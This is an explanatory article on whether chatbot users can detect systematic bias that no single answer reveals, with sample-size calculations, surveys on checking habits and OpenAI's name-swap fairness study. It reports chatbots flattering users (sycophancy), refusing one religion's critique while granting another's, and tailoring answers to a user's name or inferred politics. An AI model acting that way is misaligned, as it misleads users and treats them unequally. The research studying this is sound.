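# Whether users can detect systematic bias in chatbot answers that no single answer reveals

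## Bias in one answer and bias across many

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI models behind chatbots and writing assistants. People ask them what to buy, how to phrase a letter and what a political dispute is about. Any single answer may contain an error, which a careful reader has some chance of spotting. A chatbot can also have a systematic bias, which is a consistent lean in one direction across many answers, and this bias may not be detectable in any single answer.

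A shop's chatbot might have to choose between two vacuum cleaners that cost the same and are equally good, though one is quieter and the other holds more dust. If it recommends the quiet one 60% of the time and always gives true reasons, a customer who tries verification (checking the claims in an answer against independent sources) will find that every claim is correct. But over a million customers, the maker of the quiet one gets 200,000 more recommendations than its rival, and nothing about the two machines explains the difference.

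Each answer is one draw from the many that the model could have produced. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), a paper on visualising those possible outputs, says auditing is difficult because biased associations often sit in low-probability branches, where they go unnoticed. In the vacuum cleaner case, the bias lies in the proportions across draws, which a single draw can't show. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in politics, where techniques that are each "individually defensible" add up to a bias "only detectable in aggregate". Their scores come from LLM judges, so they measure how far models lean, not what users notice.

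### The forms it takes

Researchers who study newspapers and television met this problem long before chatbots. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes D'Alessio and Allen's review of 59 quantitative studies of partisan bias in presidential election coverage. They sorted their findings into gatekeeping (which stories editors run), coverage (how much space or airtime each party gets) and statement (the attitudes journalists put into their reporting). The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and in *The Media Bias Taxonomy*, Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) criticize the field for still defining media bias loosely and giving similar ideas different names. But the categories apply fairly well to chatbots.

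The vacuum cleaner example is a case of gatekeeping, or selection, because the chatbot picks one item and leaves the other out. Omissions are especially hard to see because the reader would have to know what else could have been included. The 2021 survey calls an exhaustive database of news stories essential for research on selection, and a customer who sees one recommendation has no comparable list of products.

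Coverage bias concerns how often something appears and at what length. A travel chatbot might mention one airline in eight out of ten itineraries. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) lists "depth" as a separate category, meaning that one side of a story gets more words. A reader can compare the lengths if both sides appear in the same answer. But if a chatbot writes three paragraphs when asked about one party and one paragraph when asked about the other, hardly anyone will see both answers.

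Tone can change even when the facts don't. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that was well received and also contained controversial claims. A writer has to end the sentence on one fact or the other, and that choice affects the tone of the whole sentence. A reader can learn almost nothing about bias from one such sentence, but regularly ending on the applause for one party and on the controversy for the other is a bias. In a much cruder example, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models*, mention an early finding that ChatGPT seemed to write positive limericks about liberal politicians and negative ones about conservatives. Anyone can tell that a single limerick is unkind, but a reader would have to compare it with one about somebody on the other side to see the political bias.

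The same goes for requests that a model treats unequally. In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms. Given the matching request about Islam, it refused to make any "blanket attack", offered to criticise specific doctrines or movements instead, and reminded the user how varied Muslims are. A user can see the refusal, but either answer is defensible on its own, and the unequal treatment is visible only when the two are compared.

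A chatbot can also treat different users differently, whereas a newspaper prints more or less the same edition for everybody. Researchers look for this with a counterfactual test, in which they change one detail of a request, such as the user's name, and compare the answers. An ordinary user never sees the answers given to someone with a different name. Answers can also vary between users because of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts support. Two people with opposite opinions may then both have their opinions confirmed.

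### Bias by what standard

These leans count as bias only relative to a standard for what the answers should look like. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as "deviation from a standard" and stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In their example, women made up 7.8% of the aerospace engineering workforce, which is a statistical bias relative to the overall population. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on a moral standard and on further facts about how the gap arose.

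The reference standard is what the answers would look like without the bias. With two equally good vacuum cleaners, the model would choose at random, picking each half the time. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule. It counts an answer as biased if a model chooses it more often than other equally valid answers, but not if it is the only correct answer. The standard therefore depends on whether the two machines are in fact equally good. If the quiet one were better, choosing it 60% of the time would be too low.

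The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar view in *Bias* (2022), that objectionable biases are systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. Requiring the departures to be systematic distinguishes a loaded coin from a run of bad luck. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the account is too broad, and gives the example of a basketball referee who always calls one kind of foul as another, equally often for both teams. The referee departs from the rules systematically but favours neither team, which looks like incompetence rather than bias. That seems right, at least for chatbots, since a model that makes the same mistake in every long division is faulty but doesn't favour any side.

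People who agree on all this can still disagree about the standard. Phan and colleagues treat bias as inconsistency. By their definition, someone who hates cats is not biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally. They therefore pair topics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and look for equal treatment. This works only if both topics in a pair deserve equal treatment. A reader who thinks one president had a worse record than the other will see evenly balanced answers as slanted. The reviewer of Kelly's book states the requirement as treating relevantly similar cases in relevantly similar ways, and most political quarrels about bias are about what counts as relevantly similar.

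Some researchers try to design test cases that are similar from the start. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave seven models legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. All seven were less even-handed on the main country pairs than on control pairs. The gap ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points on an index where the models' main scores ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. Legal equivalence is a stronger basis for comparison than political analogy because a lawyer could check it, though someone could still argue that a country's history should matter.

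No standard of neutrality will satisfy everyone, however well it is designed. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate view is also a position and silence favours whichever side is stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once, and that neutrality of effect is hopeless. Researchers can still state a standard and measure answers against it. But two people can read the same hundred answers, disagree about whether they are biased, and each be right by their own standard. Kelly writes of the "perspectival character of bias attributions", and the review of his book mentions the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see bias in others and miss their own. When a survey asks users whether a chatbot is slanted, their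 responses therefore depend on their own standards and biases as well as on the chatbot's answers.

### How many answers it takes

Nobody disputes the standard for the vacuum cleaners, so we can calculate how many answers a customer would have to read to detect the bias. If she collects ten, the biased chatbot will recommend the quiet machine six times on average. But a fair chatbot, one that chooses between the two machines at random, will also recommend it six or more times in about 38% of such batches (386 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences). If she didn't know which machine to watch, and any uneven split would make her suspicious, a fair chatbot would give her one about 75% of the time.

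How many answers would be enough? Statisticians first fix two error rates. The usual choices, which Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, set out for clinical trials, are a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none and an 80% chance, called the power, of finding a difference that is really there. For testing one proportion against a known standard, the US standards agency NIST gives this formula in *Sample sizes required*:

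n = ( ( z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

Here p₀ is the standard (0.5), p₁ is the lean the customer hopes to detect (0.6), z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. A two-sided test checks for a lean towards either machine. The top of the fraction is 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 193.9, so she needs 194 answers. She would conclude that there is bias if the quiet machine came up at least 111 times or at most 83 times.

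The size of the lean matters enormously. The same formula gives:

| Share of answers that favour one product | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 90% | 10 |

Halving the lean roughly quadruples the work. (The last row is rough, because the formula replaces the exact binomial distribution with a normal curve, which fits badly at ten answers. NIST also describes a continuity correction that would raise 194 to 204.)

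Often there is no known standard and the comparison is between two groups of answers, for instance those that go to users with one name and those that go to users with another. Both rates are then uncertain, and the number goes up. Hickey and colleagues give the formula for each group, where p̄ is the average of the two rates:

n = ( z₁ × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

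For rates of 50% and 60% this comes to just over 387, so 388 answers in each group and 776 altogether.

Both formulas assume that the answers are independent, that the chance of each outcome stays the same, and that the tester chose what to count before she looked. A real user will probably violate all three assumptions. If she checks twenty unrelated features of the answers, such as brand, price, length and tone, each at the 5% level, an unbiased chatbot will fail at least one check about 64% of the time.

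Repeating a question in the same chat is the obvious way to collect many answers, but those answers are not independent, because the earlier ones become part of the model's input. When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random digit in separate chats, it answered 7 about 70% of the time. When they repeated the question within one chat, every digit came up close to 10% of the time. Someone who tested the chatbot this way would conclude that it was fair, even though most people who asked it only once would get a 7. The bias shrank less on questions of preference, where the top choice's share fell from 89% to 68% on average.

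The assumption of a constant chance also fails. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested whether models can choose between two words with a stated probability. When that probability moved from 0.50 to 0.49, 100% of the responses went to one word, for every pair of words. With "cat" and "dog", Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to favour whichever came first. A shop's chatbot might likewise name the quiet machine every time for one phrasing of the question and its rival every time for another, with a 60% lean appearing only across all the phrasings that customers use. Repeating one phrasing 194 times would then measure the lean for that phrasing precisely, but not the overall lean. Testers have to vary the wording and, as Vo and colleagues did, shuffle the order of the options.

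### Noticing, identifying and resisting

Very few customers will run a test like this, so experiments are needed to find out what they detect. For a long time, researchers mostly examined the models rather than the people using them. Wang and colleagues retrieved 231 papers in an August 2023 search and ended up with 15 that recorded what people thought of LLMs, including some found through reference lists.

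"Detecting" a bias can mean noticing it, which is reporting that some bias is present, or identifying it, which is correctly saying what it favours. For example, a customer may feel that a chatbot is pushing something and guess that it prefers expensive brands, when it actually prefers one manufacturer. She has noticed the bias but not identified it, and if she avoids expensive brands, she may well still buy from that manufacturer.

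Resisting means being less influenced by the bias, whether or not one has noticed it. A customer who always buys whatever a consumer magazine ranks first resists completely and may notice nothing. Another may notice the bias, name the favoured manufacturer, and still buy the quiet machine because the chatbot's reasons sounded good. Failing to resist is similar to over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have been better. However, a customer whom the bias steers towards one of two equally good machines has not made a mistake.

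Nobody can tell from a single purchase whether the buyer resisted the bias. An experimenter has to compare people who used the biased chatbot with people who used a fair one. The two-group formula applies to people as it does to answers. If the bias raises the share of people who buy the quiet machine from 50% to 60%, the experiment needs 388 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

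Users can also raise false alarms, reporting bias where there is none by the standard in use. A person who suspects every chatbot catches every biased one but learns nothing, because her verdict doesn't depend on what the chatbot does. Less extreme suspicion is easy to mistake for skill at detecting bias. A customer who reports bias after any uneven split in ten answers will catch the 60% chatbot 80% of the time, the same rate as the 194-answer test. But she will also wrongly report bias in 75% of fair chatbots, compared with 5% for the test. She and the test would get the same score in an experiment that showed participants only biased chatbots, so some participants have to be shown a fair one.

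## The advice to check every answer

Chatbot users are usually advised to check the answer in front of them, and hardly ever to tally many answers. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes the warning under ChatGPT's answers: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists errors ChatGPT can make: wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations and studies, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, a similar page about its own chatbot, advises users not to treat Claude as their only source.

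UCI Libraries, at the University of California, Irvine, recommends checking chatbot answers by lateral reading, a method professional fact-checkers use, which means opening new tabs to see what outside sources say. Modesto Junior College warns that ChatGPT usually makes things up when asked for a list of sources, though its guide dates from the time of GPT-4. In 2023 Raul Moreno, who designs online courses at Oregon State University, passed on to teachers the professor Ethan Mollick's advice, "You will need to check it all."

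Some guides recommend more than checking facts. Case Western Reserve University's *LLMs and GenAI in Digital Scholarship* tells readers to look up statistics and citations, but also to "always consider who might be misrepresented or left out in the AI's answer". It advises them to watch for a writing assistant that consistently uses masculine pronouns or male examples, and to correct it. Readers can act on this advice about systematic bias because pronouns are easy to see, and a long document may contain enough of them to show a pattern that a single "he" would not.

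The same guide mentions a bias that is much harder to see, which is that a model trained on few articles by women may quote female scientists less often. A student who gets three citations, all to men, can't conclude much from them, especially if she doesn't know what share of the field's work is by women.

### What checking catches

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her town should close its main street to cars. The chatbot replies that shop sales rose 12% in a nearby town that did so, cites a study of air quality, mentions that deliveries slowed, and mildly favours the closure.

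If she looks up the sales figure and finds that sales rose 2%, she has caught a false claim. She can also search for the study to find out whether the chatbot invented it. Case Western describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT to find court cases and received several that didn't exist, which a search of a legal database would have revealed. If the study does exist, she can read it. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that ChatGPT can misunderstand a source, misquote it or mix up details from several, so it tells readers to open the links and make sure they support the answer.

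Even if everything checks out, the answer may have left out another town, where sales fell. Looking up each claim won't reveal this, because the other town isn't in any of them. Asking what is missing might, if it leads her to a general article about car-free streets that covers both towns.

Emphasis is harder to check. The answer may have three sentences on clean air and half a sentence on deliveries. She can see that imbalance, but no reference work lists the correct proportions, and someone who cares a lot about air quality would think these fair. And if the chatbot answers in favour for almost every town, whatever the local circumstances, she can't look that up unless a researcher has measured it.

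The customer with the vacuum cleaners is in the same position. She would have to keep a tally of the recommendations, and none of the warnings or guides described above includes that advice.

### Whether verification can catch bias

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) claim in the abstract of *Large Means Left* that bias, unlike hallucination (false or invented statements that a model presents as fact), "cannot be caught through data verification". They do not test this claim, and no users took part in their experiment. They put the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties, to several open-source models and found that the models leaned left. The models had to answer yes, neutral or no, so anyone could have seen an opinion in a single answer. The claim is about ordinary use, where the researchers expect the slant to come through less directly, in how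 a model skews or frames a summary.

Looking up the statements in an answer does almost nothing to counter bias if all of them are true. But a biased chatbot may get facts wrong more often in one side's favour. A reader who catches those errors removes part of the bias's effect on her, even if she never notices that they all favour the same side.

Users can also check an answer by comparing it with an independent overview, as the woman did when she found the second town. This can expose an omission, but it doesn't establish a systematic bias, since a short answer has to leave out most things and one omission may be an accident. The overview may also omit the same town as the chatbot, in which case comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

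Outside sources can also protect people who don't notice a bias, such as a customer who buys whatever a consumer magazine ranks first. So Exler and colleagues seem roughly right about noticing a systematic bias, but too pessimistic about resisting one. This is only an argument, though, because the experiments on checking described below gave people false answers rather than true answers with a slant.

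### How often people check

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. The most common methods were looking things up online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and checking what other people had written. Of the seven methods listed, only comparing the answers of several chatbots puts answers side by side, and it was one of the two least common.

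Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in the same month and got 890 usable responses to an open question about checking. About 75% described checking at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did, compared with 1.4% in the other survey. The difference probably comes from the questions, because it's easier to write "I always check" than to maintain that claim when a form asks how often you take each of seven steps.

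Records of actual conversations give a lower figure. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them, questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8%, and identified context that it might be missing in 20.3%. These numbers are compatible with the surveys, because a person who checks one conversation in ten can truthfully say that she checks sometimes. Anthropic also acknowledges that the chats contain no trace of checks made elsewhere, such as in another browser tab, and that its users are probably early adopters.

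Users fact-checked Claude in 5.5% of conversations where it produced something like a document or a piece of code, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished to users, or that they may be testing it elsewhere.

What prompts people to check matters at least as much as how often they check. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd or contradicts what they already know. The researchers worry that these people won't check answers whose only errors are hard to spot. The problem is worse for systematic bias, because a chatbot can be biased for years without giving a single answer that looks suspicious.

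The warnings probably don't change this much. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, wrote that the effect of small disclaimers on public trust was unknown. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) later reported that disclaimers did little to reduce trust in AI content, and that some participants took them as a sign of honesty, which made them more confident. On average, participants rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.11 when it was a banner at the top and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. If people can rate the influence of a disclaimer they never saw, the ratings may not mean much. When Kelley and colleagues had respondents highlight phrases they found helpful or unhelpful, instructions to verify results did much better than reminders that AI makes mistakes. Some respondents also asked how they were supposed to verify the results.

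### What happens when the answer is wrong

To measure over-reliance, researchers usually give people a wrong answer and see whether they adopt it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people had answered each question correctly without help. Participants saw a response to each question from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The responses included an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. Each error was a false statement in a single answer, and the sources were real and mostly accurate, so a participant had a good chance of catching it.

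| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them reject wrong answers, but even in the best case about two thirds of the final answers were wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants got 37.0% right if they clicked on a source and 24.2% if they had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't.

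When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources also raised people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Several participants wrote that the presence of links alone made a response more credible. That could be a problem with slanted answers, because a chatbot that picks only the facts that favour one side can cite excellent sources for all of them, and a reader who clicks will find that each source supports its claim. Kim and colleagues did not test such answers.

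The study did find that people can notice problems within an answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the country 213 million of the continent's roughly 430 million people, which is about half, but concluded that it had more than two thirds. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time after reading these explanations and 16.7% of the time after reading wrong explanations that were consistent. But the vacuum cleaner answers contain no contradictions.

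People may also check a chatbot's answers by asking the chatbot itself. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet over-reliance persisted. Participants who trusted the chatbot highly were keen to keep talking to it and less keen to use outside sources, so they used it to verify its own answers. A chatbot with a systematic bias may well repeat that bias when someone asks it to confirm an answer.

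In a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults, Warren and colleagues tested labels that show how confident a model is or where its information came from. Each participant judged one example conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, before and after learning whether the answer was correct. The labels had a small effect on first impressions, which disappeared once people learned the truth. That is reassuring about factual errors, which people often discover. But a customer who bought the quiet vacuum cleaner will never be told that the chatbot's advice was lopsided, and because the vacuum cleaner works fine, using it won't reveal the bias either.

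All this research depends on having a falsehood to trace. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment that planted plausible misinformation in a model's responses and measured how much of it influenced people's final work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier experiments, with a column for how each introduced the AI's error. An answer that is true but one-sided contains no such error to list.

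### The case for checking anyway

Checking answers is still worthwhile. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but didn't open any. An extra minute is worth spending to avoid citing an invented case in a court filing, and it is far less work than collecting 194 answers about vacuum cleaners to look for bias.

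The advice is also general. Someone who looks up a claim doesn't need to know which model wrote it, what the model was trained on or which way it leans, and the same habit works for medicine, law and travel. More specific advice, such as watching for masculine pronouns, helps only with the bias it names. Reading other sources can also show people options and arguments that the chatbot left out, which protects them a little against biases nobody has warned them about.

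A minute of checking per question adds up. As one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents put it, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of using a chatbot, so it's reasonable to check only the answers where a mistake would do serious harm. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said they double-check when the subject is important or the stakes are high. This works well for errors, which mostly harm the person who believes them. But a small bias in recommendations of cheap, everyday products costs each customer almost nothing, so she has little reason to check, even though the bias may be worth a lot of money to the manufacturer.

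Better models may further weaken the habit of checking. In The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says that OpenAI will keep telling users to double-check until the chatbot is "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". A chatbot could meet that standard and still recommend the quiet vacuum cleaner 60% of the time. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they used to check but stopped as they came to trust the results. If the answers are accurate, people who stop checking will miss few factual errors, but they will no longer see the other sources that might have offset a slant.

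## ChatGPT answers that change with the user's name

Users can't look up what a chatbot would have told them under a different name, the way they could look up a sales figure it gave them. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its Memory feature, which keeps details from earlier chats, or in custom instructions, a profile that the user writes. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The paper defines "first-person fairness" as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, as opposed to someone it assesses, such as a job applicant.

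The shorter conference version of *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for five simple projects "for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the user's name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time and education projects 5%. For Ashley, the split was 52% to 48%. An engineering student called Ashley who got education projects would see that ChatGPT had misunderstood her, but she would probably blame the abbreviation. She couldn't know from her own answer that ChatGPT rarely suggests education projects to users called Anthony.

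### How OpenAI compared the answers

The researchers ran a counterfactual test on real chats by having a model answer the first message of each chat again under different names. They left out later messages because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. For gender, they used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names in US records of births from 1960 to 2023. For race, they used 320 names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women. The model answered each message under two names from each group, which made four pairs to compare.

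In the 2024 version, Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, classified about 11.4 million messages, of which 30.1% fitted one of 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. They kept at most 20,000 messages per task and added 100,000 drawn at random from all chats, for a total of 1.1 million distinct messages.

GPT-4o also rated the pairs. The researchers gave it the message and both answers, and it rated whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. They left out which answer had gone to which name. When they included this in early trials, GPT-4o labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the names. They also had it rate each pair in both orders, because the order affected its ratings.

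Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. Suppose the rater flags every pair in which one person gets education projects and the other gets engineering. Ashley gets education and Anthony gets engineering in 0.48 × 0.95 = 45.6% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.52 × 0.05 = 2.6%, so the net rate is 43%. If both names got each kind of project half the time, both rates would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

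To protect privacy, the researchers designed and debugged the method on two public collections of chats. GPT-4o processed the private chats after personal information was removed, and produced only totals and short descriptions such as "uses simpler language".

Eloundou and colleagues then checked the model's ratings against those of paid human raters, using about 50 public pairs for each comparison. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.86 for gender and 0.75 for Asian and White names, but only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. For Black and White names, it was 0.76 in the 2024 version and 0.67 in the conference version. For the conference version, they also tried models from other companies as raters. These did not agree much better with people overall, though the largest Llama model reached 0.69 on Hispanic and White names.

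The human raters saw both answers side by side and knew what to look for. Their agreement with GPT-4o makes its gender ratings more credible, but a user who sees only one answer is much less able to detect bias.

### How often the answers differed

In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest in open-ended writing, especially stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2%. The other five stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from custom instructions. Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy or other measures of quality by gender or race.

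Much of the reduction in bias seems to come from the last stages of training. Before reinforcement learning, which steers a model towards preferred answers, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times larger. When asked what 44:4 was, that earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about adults and infants, and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes. The finished model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

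The researchers also had GPT-4o look for differences that weren't necessarily harmful. The figures below are for GPT-4o mini, and 50% would mean no difference.

| Task | Feature | Pairs in which the answer to the woman's name had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | Simpler language | 52.1% |
| All chats | Conciseness | 51.3% |
| Career advice | Friendlier tone | 53.5% |
| Writing a story | Female pronouns for the main character | 52.7% |

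GPT-4o's judgements of simple language had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's, and the researchers expect human ratings to be even closer to 50%. A woman who gets friendly career advice has no reason to suspect bias, because men get it almost as often.

### Two jokes about oil

In one public chat, a user asked for a short joke about China's falling demand for oil, using the idea of an "expensive desire". Under the name Kimberly, ChatGPT joked that demand had peaked faster than the speaker's desire for a designer handbag, which became a sports car under the name Robert. Human raters gave the pair 0.78 on a scale where 1 means everyone saw a harmful stereotype.

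Neither joke would stand out on its own. Kimberly might find the handbag a bit clichéd, but she would have to see Robert's joke to suspect that her name had influenced hers. Even then, two jokes prove little, because ChatGPT might give Robert a handbag next time. The pair is also far from typical, because the researchers picked it from more than 100,000 to test the raters on extreme cases.

Another user asked what RRSO was. When the user's name was Stephanie, ChatGPT explained that RRSO is an operation to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes, which reduces the risk of cancer, but when the name was Robert, it listed guesses, starting with "Regional Radiation Safety Officer". That answer would have been useless to Robert if his sister had just been offered the operation.

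### How many answers one user would need

A determined user could run her own test. She could put a man's name in her custom instructions, ask the same questions in new chats and compare the answers with those she gets under her own name. The formulas from the opening section, with the same error rates, give the number of comparisons she would need:

| Difference | Measured rate | Comparisons needed |
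|---|---|---|
| Education projects for "ece" | 48% for Ashley, 5% for Anthony | 16 answers under each name |
| Friendlier tone in career advice | 53.5% of pairs | 1,600 pairs |
| Simpler language in all chats | 52.1% of pairs | 4,449 pairs |
| Harmful gender stereotypes in random chats | Below 0.1% net | More than 8,000 pairs |

The last figure is a rough estimate. GPT-4o mini produced about one reversed stereotype for every ten ordinary ones, so at a net rate of 0.1%, about 11 pairs in 10,000 would show the ordinary stereotype and one would show the reverse. Detecting that lean of about 90% takes around ten pairs that show either stereotype, and she would have to read more than 8,000 pairs to find ten.

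A user could do the "ece" test in an afternoon, but only if she already knew which question to ask. When the researchers changed "5 simple projects" to "some simple projects", the difference between the answers for the two names disappeared. Someone who chose that wording would conclude that ChatGPT treats Ashley and Anthony alike. A difference between one woman's name and one man's might also come from those two names rather than from gender, which is why the researchers used 15 women's names and 15 men's names.

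### How far to trust the rates

OpenAI's staff tested the company's own models, used one of its models as the rater, and worked mostly with chats that outsiders can't see. But they published their instructions, so others can repeat the test on public chats. They also published an unflattering figure for stories, although it is for the oldest model they tested.

Names are also a rough signal of who someone is. The study covered two genders, four racial groups, English messages and mostly American names. More importantly, people in different groups write differently and ask about different things, so swapping the name on an identical message can't detect bias triggered by how someone writes. Eloundou and colleagues cite Poole-Dayan and others, who found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English.

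All six models are at least two years old, so their rates are a poor guide to current models. Better training may have reduced the differences since then, but chatbots that remember more about their users have more information that could affect their answers.

### Answers that follow a user's politics

ChatGPT can also respond to political views that it infers from what a user has told it. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Kekülluoğlu (2025) told it opposite views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, to imitate Republican and Democratic voters without naming a party. They entered these views as custom instructions or discussed them until ChatGPT saved them to Memory. Then, in new chats, they asked GPT-4o eight questions about other subjects, and they asked the same questions from an account with no stated views.

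When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes, light regulation and secure borders to the user with Republican custom instructions. It suggested education for girls, renewable energy and support for human rights, among other things, to the Democratic user. "Secure borders" is plainly a political answer, but a user who agrees with it may simply think it sensible, and won't learn that someone else got renewable energy. Differences in word choice were less obvious. "Local" and "economy" appeared more in the Republican answers, and "global" and "democracy" more in the Democratic ones. ChatGPT's choice of news stories showed no clear political pattern, and its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

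This is a small study, and chance could explain some of the differences. Karadal and Kekülluoğlu asked six of the eight questions only once per condition. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two answers combined. With custom instructions, the overlap between the Republican and Democratic answers averaged 0.24. The overlap between the two sets of Republican answers, one from custom instructions and one from Memory, was 0.23, so these differed about as much as answers to users with opposite views. The two sets of Democratic answers were more alike, with an overlap of 0.30. The border and church suggestions are still hard to attribute to chance, but measuring the size of the effect would take many repeated answers. The study also had no participants, so it didn't test whether users would notice the effect.

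Whether these differences are bias depends on the standard. They are if ChatGPT should give everyone the same answer to the same question. Some users may prefer answers that fit their values, but a person who mentions her opinion on guns hasn't necessarily asked for a conservative view of how to improve the world.

### What users say they notice

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about bias with 25 ChatGPT users, held between February and September 2024. Nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. Twenty-three described bias of some kind. Two of them had compared answers about men and women. One saw ChatGPT write about "grace" and a "beautiful dress" for female chief executives and about leadership for male ones. The other noticed that it wrote "Mr. President" for men but "Miss" for the participant's mother, who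 was also a president. A third participant noticed bias in a single answer, because ChatGPT had replaced their androgynous name with women's names.

Most participants said they recognised bias because they knew the subject. That helps when an answer contradicts what a person knows, but an engineer called Ashley can know circuits well and still not know how ChatGPT answers Anthony. Some participants hadn't encountered bias themselves but had heard about it from friends or on Reddit. One knew, for example, that requests for a picture of an astronaut tended to produce an American with a US flag. Word of mouth can bring together answers given to different people, which a user with one name doesn't otherwise see. But it probably works best for biases that show up in a striking picture, and people have little to post about a two-point difference in how simple the language is.

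The interviewers also showed participants stories that ChatGPT 3.5 had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person". The request named the gender, so this did not test for bias based on the user's name, and many of the stereotypes were plain in a single story. For one of the four story requests, participants saw all the versions together. The interviewers asked directly about assumptions and offence and had no set of stories known to be fair, so the interviews can't measure how often people miss a bias or see one that isn't there.

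One man recognised that a single story might not reveal bias. He didn't mind whether ChatGPT made "a person" male or female, but added, "If there is some unequal distribution, then there might be some sort of bias". Gaba and colleagues had collected 40 of these stories. Of these, 22 used "she", 15 used "he" and three used neither. If ChatGPT had chosen between "she" and "he" at random in the other 37, the split would have been at least that uneven about a third of the time.

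## Autocomplete that favours one side of an issue

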